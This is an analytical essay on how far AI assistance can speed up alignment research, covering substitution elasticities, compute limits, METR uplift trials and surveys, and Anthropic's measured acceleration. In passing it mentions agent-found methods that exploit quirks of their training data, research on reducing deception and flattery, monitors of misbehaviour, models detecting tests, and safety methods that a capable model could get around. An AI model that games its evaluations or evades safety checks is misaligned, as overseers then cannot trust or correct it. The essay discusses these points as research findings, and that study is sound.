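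A single elasticity may also be the wrong way to describe very large changes, because the first ten extra experiments might save a lot of thought and the next thousand might save none. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate elasticities where the ratio of inputs varies only about twofold, and calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. Cunningham likewise recommends working out how people's use of time changes at each level of speedup instead of assuming a constant elasticity.

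Forethought also gives a reason to expect more substitution over time. Long-run elasticity estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because people find new ways to make better use of whatever has become abundant. For example, an alignment group could build a good benchmark once instead of interpreting each experiment by hand.

### Cheap trials in place of research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that AI might not need it, because running enough cheap experiments could produce the same findings. In the study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The single measure of success was the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. Two researchers spent seven days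 tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% after another five days.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. People choosing carefully would presumably have ruled these out. But the agents benefited from a little human direction. They made faster progress and ended with a higher score when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because otherwise they converged on a few similar ideas.

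*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tests the value of human choice more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce known problems such as deception and flattery. The agents started from an experienced safety researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well.

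This is good evidence that, on such problems, many cheap trials can replace an expert's choice of where to start. Human ideas may still matter, though, because the agents in both groups first read a survey of the published research. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey in one run on flattery, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%.

The study also found that the agents' best methods beat the researchers' own ideas on all seven problems for which there were human ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. Still, a team with a fast, cheap test would also try many ideas and keep the best, and the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with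 $150 for a researcher.

The researchers instead applied their judgment beforehand, when they validated three to five benchmarks for each problem. Agents that optimized for only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally. Each attempt also took only about 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, because nobody can run hundreds of attempts that long.

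Online companies face a similar choice when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) found that the best number of tests for Netflix was typically much larger than the number it ran, although the average quality of the ideas might fall as it tested more. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) describes a 2020 result that a company should test many ideas with small samples, instead of a few ideas thoroughly, if a few ideas are far better than all the others. Alignment research may well have a few such ideas, but small tests can find them only if the tests measure the right thing.

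### When more experiments don't settle what a result means

In drug research, faster execution did not stop the cost of each new drug from rising. Chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as in the early 1980s, and testing them became much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) attributes the rising cost partly to early tests that predicted effects in patients poorly. In its model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and effects in patients can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested.

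The same arithmetic applies to fifty ideas for training a model. Suppose the quality of the ideas and their scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5, and the team picks the idea with the highest score. On average, that idea will be 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the correlation is 0.4, the team has to test about 240 ideas to do as well, and if it is 0.3, about 6,600. A better benchmark can therefore help more than running a hundred times as many experiments, and designing one takes judgment.

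The April study had this problem. The agents found their best method on chat data, and it recovered 94% of the gap on math but only 47% on coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it poorly there, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. Running more experiments on the same data would not have revealed this dependence.

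In alignment research, nobody can measure how well a test correlates with what it stands for. A drug company eventually learns whether a drug works in patients, but alignment researchers have only indirect tests. Anthropic also notes that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them.

More studies help less if they all depend on the same judgment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.5, ten studies are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are as informative as about 2, so executing more studies adds little after the first few.

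Experiments can sometimes replace interpretation too. In the emergent misalignment project, experiments with control datasets settled questions the group would otherwise have had to argue about. If such a control takes an hour instead of a week, someone still has to raise the doubt, but researchers can test it right away.

The elasticity is therefore probably high for choosing among ideas that a trustworthy test can score, and close to zero for deciding whether the test is trustworthy. Suppose judgment takes 30% of the time, split equally between choosing and interpreting. If extra trials replace all of the choosing and none of the interpreting, the maximum speedup rises from 3.3x to 6.7x. That is a large gain, but well short of the 11x that an elasticity of 0.5 would give for judgment as a whole. The gain also requires that people don't have to interpret each extra trial individually.

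## Limits from compute and experiment time

Testing fifty ideas instead of the most promising one takes about fifty times as much computing power. Hardware can also limit teams that test fewer ideas. Suppose a team has enough hardware for seven one-day experiments a week, but its researchers only have time to prepare four. If AI lets them prepare forty, they can still run only seven, which is 1.75 times as many as before. To speed up further, the team has to get more hardware or learn more from each experiment, for example by catching bugs before a run starts.

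More hardware doesn't always make a single experiment finish sooner. Each step in training a model starts from the result of the previous one, and spreading a step over more processors speeds it up only up to a point. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for it, no matter how fast AI writes the code.

### Labor and compute in one formula

Greenblatt's rough formula for AI research and development, in his Redwood Research post, combines the two inputs:

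research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is serial labor acceleration and C is the growth in experiment compute. This is a Cobb-Douglas function with labor and compute as the inputs instead of execution and judgment. The exponents add up to 1, so ten times faster labor with ten times as much compute makes research ten times faster. Doubling labor speed alone makes research 46% faster, and doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster.

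Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds 0.7 or 0.3 for labor somewhat plausible. He doesn't calculate what a tenfold speedup would take, but the formula implies that, with compute fixed, L has to be 10^(1/labor exponent). The last column below applies Amdahl's law to that result.

| Labor exponent | Research speedup from 4x labor | Labor acceleration for 2x research | Labor acceleration for 10x research | Judgment share must be below |
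|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.7x | 27x | 3.7% |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 3.5x | 66x | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 10x | 2,154x | 0.05% |

A judgment share just under 10% limits labor acceleration to about 10x, which speeds up research only 3.5x at a labor exponent of 0.55. With 30x faster labor, a tenfold research speedup requires only 2.6 times as much compute.

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x, so the 66x and 2,154x figures are extrapolations and could be far too low. If labor and compute are complements, research speed has a ceiling. Forethought calculated this ceiling with equal weights on labor and compute. It ranges from 2x to 100x, depending on which of economists' estimates of how well one input replaces another is used. With equal weights, a tenfold speedup at fixed compute is impossible at any labor speed if the elasticity of substitution is below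 about 0.77.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, faster researchers do not speed up algorithmic progress. The paper makes the assumption partly to simplify the model, so the assumption is better read as an extreme case than as an estimate.

### How much labor acceleration would double AI progress

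AI also improves because companies train models with more compute, and faster researchers don't speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If research labor speeds up fourfold, algorithmic research goes 2.15 times faster, and overall AI progress goes about 1.75 times faster (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

To double the pace of AI progress, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times faster, which takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3x. A labor exponent of 0.7 would lower that requirement to 3.7x, and an exponent of 0.3 would raise it to 21x. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x.

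Anthropic's figure is much higher. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift that the company's staff had reported in a survey. The stated reason is that compute is "also a key ingredient", because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic needed the estimate because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

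If that uplift means serial labor acceleration, Anthropic expects making labor 40 times faster to only double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this. His formula gives about 5.4x faster progress for the same labor acceleration, though 40x is slightly outside the range where he trusts it. To get 2x, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is lower than any he considers plausible. The survey may instead have measured something looser. Greenblatt's guess for serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and a survey figure of 40x might correspond to a much smaller true acceleration. Anthropic mentions estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output but doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

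Later evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, AI had nearly doubled the speed of progress within six months of Anthropic's statement, and it is hard to believe that uplift had grown nearly tenfold in that time. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

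Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research doubled in speed, labor must have become 3.5 times faster if compute stayed the same, but only twice as fast if compute also doubled. A speedup measured while a company's compute is growing therefore overstates what AI would do for a safety team whose compute stays the same.

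### Five researchers on 900 times as much labor

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee. The copies had the same skills but thought 30 times faster, giving a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on additional hardware. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected AI progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times faster under these conditions.

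Each researcher first thought about one of their own projects that had taken at least a month, then estimated how soon several years' worth of progress would arrive. The table shows their answers converted into speedups.

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for the next 3 years' worth, 2–2.5x for 10 years' worth, 3x for 30 |
| 2 | 2–10x | 3.3x for 5 years' worth |
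| 3 | 8–11x, possibly far more | 20x for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' worth, 2.5–3.3x for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years' worth, 5–10x for 10 |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a shortage of compute was already delaying experiments, so more labor wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. They disagreed about whether the effect would grow or fade. One expected researchers to use up the readily available improvements and then need more compute. Another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind current language models), which would reward exploratory work.

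The biggest disagreements were about how much more the AI copies could learn from the same compute. Researcher 5 thought eliminating bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while Researchers 3 and 4 expected 2x to 5x. Estimates of the speedup from allocating people and hardware better ranged from 5% for a whole project to between 10x and 100x. One researcher doubted that choosing experiments better would help much, because many people are already good at it and noisy data limit how good anyone can get.

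Some of these gains depend on judgment. An AI that only carries out instructions can fix coding errors, watch a run around the clock and stop it when it fails. Setting priorities between projects, or deciding that an experiment on a small model would answer the same question and use less compute, requires choosing and interpreting. One researcher's definition of a bug also included running an experiment and then realizing that the question was misguided. If people keep making these judgments, AI can help but won't make the decisions 30 times faster, so the upper estimates don't apply to research that people direct.

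The interviews also leave the labor exponent uncertain. Even if only the 30-fold increase in speed mattered, and not the extra copies, a 2x speedup would imply an exponent of about 0.2 and a 20x speedup about 0.9. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks and thought the group best represented people who expect fairly fast AI progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents could run whole experiments, although the scenario assumes AI far more capable than today's.

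### How much compute alignment research needs

The formula and the interviews are both about making AI more capable. Some alignment research needs much less compute, so its labor exponent should be higher.

Conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence of deception, requires a language model to talk to but hardly any experiments. If the labor exponent were 0.9, a tenfold speedup would require 13x labor acceleration instead of 66x, and the judgment share could be as high as 7.7%. But judgment also takes the most time in this kind of research, and a looser compute limit doesn't help much if human thinking caps the speedup at 2x or 3x.

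Studies on small models often need little compute per experiment. Forethought's interviewees said that writing the code is usually the bottleneck in small experiments, so faster coding should help these the most. Braun's team found that faster coding helps less once the experiments move to larger models.

Sometimes researchers have to run experiments on the larger models. One interviewee pointed out that training with human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers who had tested it only on the early models could have dismissed one of the main methods of alignment training. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a safety method that works on a small model may fail on one capable enough to get around it.

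Research on the most capable models needs the most compute, especially if it involves training them rather than just prompting them. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) expects much of the remaining work to be compute-heavy in this way. He doubts that alignment is missing only one clever idea and wants ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following. For such work, Greenblatt's exponents may be about right, or may even overstate how much labor contributes.

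Many projects combine all three kinds of work. Suppose a project spends 30% of its time on conceptual work, 40% on work with small models and 30% on tests with a frontier model. If AI speeds these up by 2x, 10x and 3x respectively, the project takes 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 29% of the original time, a speedup of 3.4x. Making the small-model work instantaneous would raise the speedup only to 4x.

### The compute that safety teams get

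A company can multiply its safety teams' compute without buying or renting more, by moving some from other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) described how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20.

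Raising that share to 20% would give safety work 3.3 times as much compute. If Greenblatt's exponents apply, the extra compute alone would speed up safety research 1.7x, and the labor acceleration needed for a tenfold speedup would fall from 66x to 25x. A 25x acceleration is still large, but it would allow a judgment share of up to 4% instead of 1.5%.

The 6% covers a single week, and any such figure depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions better, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and have outside auditors check the figures. They would count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, which could lower the published safety share.

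Alignment teams have not always received the compute they were promised. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, reported that the team never got its promised 20% of compute and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* in 2026 put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI says the commitment was for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team.

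A team that gets 2% of the compute instead of the 20% it planned for has a tenth as much to work with. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would go at about 35% of the planned pace, and AI assistance would have to make its people work 6.6 times faster to restore the planned pace.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers does not change when AI reaches new capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays them and so gives safety research more time before each one arrives. For a team limited by human judgment, that time could be worth more than the extra compute, because it gives people more hours to think.

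A team can also use extra compute without giving people much more to judge, by repeating one experiment on a much larger model. People still have only one result to interpret, and they learn whether the finding holds on the kind of model that matters.

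## Measured speedups from AI assistance

Experiments, surveys, company records and benchmark scores give some evidence of how much AI has sped up technical work. Most of this evidence concerns software development or research on making AI more capable, which AI probably speeds up more than alignment research.

The methods also measure different quantities. Experiments usually measure how long a given task takes, surveys measure what people believe AI does for them, and benchmark scores reflect a whole company's progress.

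### Experiments with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

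That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports both trials' results as changes in time per task, which the table converts into speedups.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Speedup | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
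| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also contributed. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

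Holding back a single task like that can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.1x. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured speedup is 1.1x.

The time records were also less reliable than in the first trial. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them.

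These problems get worse as AI improves, because more people refuse to work without it and withhold the tasks where it helps most. The comparison also becomes more burdensome, since someone still has to do all the work by hand. Experiments that compare work with and without AI may therefore become impractical just as the speedups become large enough to matter for plans that need tenfold gains.

### Experiments with two models

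In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud ran a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

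This 1.8x speedup is the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6. The speedup over working without AI is 1.8 times whatever speedup Opus 4.6 gave, which the pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times faster at this task, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times faster. If Opus 4.6 made them 4 times faster, Fable 5 made them 7.2 times faster.

The task also required little human judgment, since METR had chosen the problem and anyone could tell from the running time whether a change had worked. Suppose an alignment project takes eight hours of similar work with Opus 4.6, plus eight hours of choosing the question and interpreting the answer, which neither model speeds up. Switching to Fable 5 would shorten the project from 16 hours to 12.4, a speedup of only 1.3x.

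An accidental experiment found a much smaller effect. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers using it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, for about two and a half weeks. Yining Hua of Harvard studied how much work they merged. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, losing the better model barely changed developers' merge rates. Five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably raise merge rates either, but starting to use a coding agent raised them far more than changing models did.

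Hua's result is compatible with METR's. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may be smaller than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and some of the work developers merged in those weeks had probably begun earlier. Merging also usually depends on other people, while METR's participants could improve their result without waiting for anyone's approval. If reviewers were already the bottleneck, developers who wrote code faster would have had more changes waiting for review but not many more merged.

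### What people report

Surveys cost less to run and can cover whole jobs instead of single tasks. METR's survey of 349 technical workers included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median reported effect of AI was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The survey measured value in three ways, two of which roughly match notions of uplift introduced earlier. One question was how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, which is close to serial labor acceleration. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is parallel labor acceleration.

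The second number should be larger, but METR found no clear sign of this. Respondents may have given similar numbers whatever the question was, based on a general impression of how much AI helps.

On a question worded the same way for each date, the median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The sample was not representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who find AI useful may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it.

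METR looked closely at the seven people who reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions, and could not confirm any of these gains. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of another two answers, and two more did not contain enough information to assess. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

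METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. If people's pay equaled the value of their work with AI, and losing AI reduced that value by 29%, this would correspond to a gain of 1.4x, the bottom of the range respondents reported directly. But employers receive much of the value of AI tools, so workers may be willing to pay less than the tools are worth, and METR gives the answer little weight.

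METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR thinks this may be because they knew about the first trial, in which developers thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. They may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

### Anthropic's surveys

Self-reports from Anthropic are much higher, and have risen quickly.

| Date | Respondents | Reported gain |
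|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of AI | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Spring 2026 | 130 people in a poll on Slack | Median 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Staff using internal models, reporting informally | About 12x |

In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, people immediately suspected that the first figure was inflated, partly because of METR's first trial. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

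A larger sample, such as the 130 people in the spring poll, doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most respondents share. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff compare the time their current tasks take with the time those tasks would take without AI. That comparison measures the speedup on new tasks, which overstates the gain in value. METR therefore recommends defining the question carefully, asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the researchers.

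Greenblatt estimated a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x for the same period as the 4x poll. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the serial speedup for research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. These figures are informed observers' estimates rather than timed measurements.

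Two known errors could explain most of the gap between 4x and 1.55x. In METR's survey, the median for speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported was a gain in speed and the same ratio applied to them, their gain in value was 1.9x to 2.7x. People may also misjudge speed itself. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 as well gives 1.2x to 1.8x. Those developers used much weaker tools, so the second correction may no longer be right, but the calculation shows that a 4x self-report is compatible with a labor acceleration below 2x.

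### From code to finished products

Company records avoid the errors people make when they estimate their own productivity. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models began working by themselves for longer. The timing is good evidence that AI caused this eightfold increase, although Anthropic warns that the figure overstates the gain in productivity.

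Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard coding benchmark's automated tests. An organization that counts changes passing their tests would therefore overestimate its usable output by about a factor of two. Counting merged changes is better, but only if reviewers maintain their standards as the volume grows.

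A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If the two figures describe the same projects, each release now takes up to about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

That is roughly what one would expect if writing code had become much faster but deciding what to build, checking it and preparing it for release had not. In a Cobb-Douglas model with everything else held constant, the two figures imply an exponent of about 0.25 for coding activity, so doubling coding activity would raise releases by 19%.

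Something other than a bottleneck could also explain the gap. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or developers may put more improvements into each release. The 180% increase is also the largest in the study, so the gap is probably smaller for an average project. Still, the number of releases is a closer measure of what a software company wants than the amount of code is, and it rose much less.

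The software company studied by He and colleagues fits the same pattern, since its merged pull requests tripled while human comments on them grew much more slowly. In alignment research, experiments correspond to code, and findings that other researchers can rely on correspond to releases.

### The pace of a whole company

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure the end result directly by estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

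The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Benchmarks also cover mostly well-specified tasks, and the models are approaching the maximum score on more and more benchmarks.

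METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli's argument also concerns compute for experiments, so METR's view on training compute does not fully answer it.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. The published benchmark trend is therefore only part of the evidence, and outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the rest.

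Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In August, it said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under 2x and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated 1.97x. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

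The change was faster than some careful observers expected. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### How much faster researchers must have become

An AI company's overall pace of progress differs from the speed of its researchers. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and uses a labor exponent of 0.55. The table below uses these figures to convert between the two for METR's estimates. It assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale, so AI's share of a doubling is 1.7x, and that experiment compute grew as fast as before.

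| Estimate of overall pace | Part due to AI | Implied serial labor acceleration | Largest possible judgment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest) | 1.1x | 1.2x | 82% |
| 1.4x (models from all developers) | 1.3x | 2.0x | 50% |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 3.5x | 28% |
| 2.9x (highest) | 2.3x | 7.4x | 13% |

The last column follows from Amdahl's law. If researchers are now 3.5 times as productive, the judging they still do can't have taken more than 28% of their time before AI, unless AI has also made judging faster or extra experiments have replaced some of it. This limit applies to people who build more capable models, and alignment researchers could spend a much larger share of their time judging.

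Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a considerably higher number from the same assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

1. For AI progress as a whole to double in speed, algorithmic progress has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in training compute contributes the rest. Cotra widens this range to 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
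2. If labor and experiment compute matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, which is 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labor, and after several months the necessary acceleration may be about 10x.

Cotra considers the 10x very uncertain but notes that it matches the 12x that Anthropic's staff report informally. This support is weaker if staff still overestimate as much as Greenblatt thought they did in spring, when they reported 4x and Greenblatt estimated 1.55x. By the same ratio, 12x would correspond to about 4.7x, which is closer to the 3.5x in the table.

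The third step explains much of the difference from the table, and the correction is reasonable. As research gets harder, each discovery takes more work, so the rate of discovery alone understates how much faster people are working. The right size for the correction depends on how quickly good ideas run out, which is difficult to measure while the rate of discovery is changing.

If Cotra is right, a company where people still set the direction already has a tenfold serial labor acceleration, but its research is going only two to three times as fast.

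### The absence of visible bottlenecks

According to Mowshowitz, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the finding as covering the next year.

This seems to conflict with the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which software releases rose far less than code, but the two results concern different stages of different kinds of work. An AI company can score a new training method on a benchmark soon after an agent has tried it. Before software is released, someone may also have to decide what users need, and several people may have to approve the result. Anthropic also has a strong incentive to reorganize its work around whatever AI does fastest, and ordinary software projects may have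 adapted less.

A bottleneck can also be hard to see until research is already much faster. Suppose judgment takes 20% of a group's time, which limits the overall speedup to 5x. Doubling the speed of execution makes the group 1.7 times as fast, a second doubling makes it 2.5 times as fast, and a third makes it 3.3 times as fast. The group is then two-thirds of the way to its limit, but its members could truthfully report that nothing was stopping them from speeding up further, because every improvement in AI so far had made them noticeably faster.

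The gains shrink with each doubling. The first makes the group 67% faster, the third 33% and the fifth 11%. A company that tracked execution speed separately from research pace would see this pattern well before reaching the ceiling. Anthropic may have such data, since the redacted material includes details of bottlenecks.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". If AI takes over those parts from people within the next year, progress could keep accelerating, but that would not be evidence of how far human-directed assistance can go.

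### Evidence from people who work on safety

The assessment doesn't separate alignment research from the rest of Anthropic's work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The overall figure of 1.9x would be much the same whether alignment research there sped up more than the company's average or hardly at all, because safety work uses little of the compute and adds little to benchmark scores.

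METR's staff probably do work closer to alignment research than most people in these studies. They test what AI systems can do, how reliably monitors catch misbehavior and whether models can detect that they are being tested. In February 2026 Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with Claude Code and estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The transcripts cover the tasks for which staff chose to use the agent, and omit time spent deciding what to test or discussing what a result meant. Someone who gets a sixfold time saving on tasks that used to fill a third of the week works only 1.4 times as fast overall.

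Braun, who works on an alignment team, has the impression that AI sped up recent work on toy models by 1.5x to 2x, but this is one person's judgment. In separate experiments, AI agents far outperformed two researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. These experiments used an alignment problem and recorded the time, but they measured automated research rather than AI assistance directed by people, because the agents chose their own methods and a single score replaced most of the interpretation.

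METR's fixed-task design could provide the missing measurement of whether a better AI model shortens the judgment steps, planning and interpreting, or only the work between them. Experimenters could give two groups of researchers different AI models and ask both to explain a trained model's strange behavior. The experimenters would already know the correct explanation, and each group would record the hours it spent planning and interpreting.

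## Whether choosing, interpreting and evaluating must stay human

Human judgment limits how much AI can speed up alignment research only while people do the judging. They may do it because AI does it badly, a reason that will disappear if models become good enough. They may also have reasons to keep doing it even when AI does it well, for example because the AI would be judging research on its own safety. Only reasons of this second kind make the limit permanent, and testing how well AI can judge research won't settle whether those reasons are sound.

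### Choosing what to work on

To choose a problem in alignment research, researchers first pick a concern, such as how people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. They then turn it into a question with some measure of success and pick methods to try. AI is already good at picking methods once people have made the other decisions.

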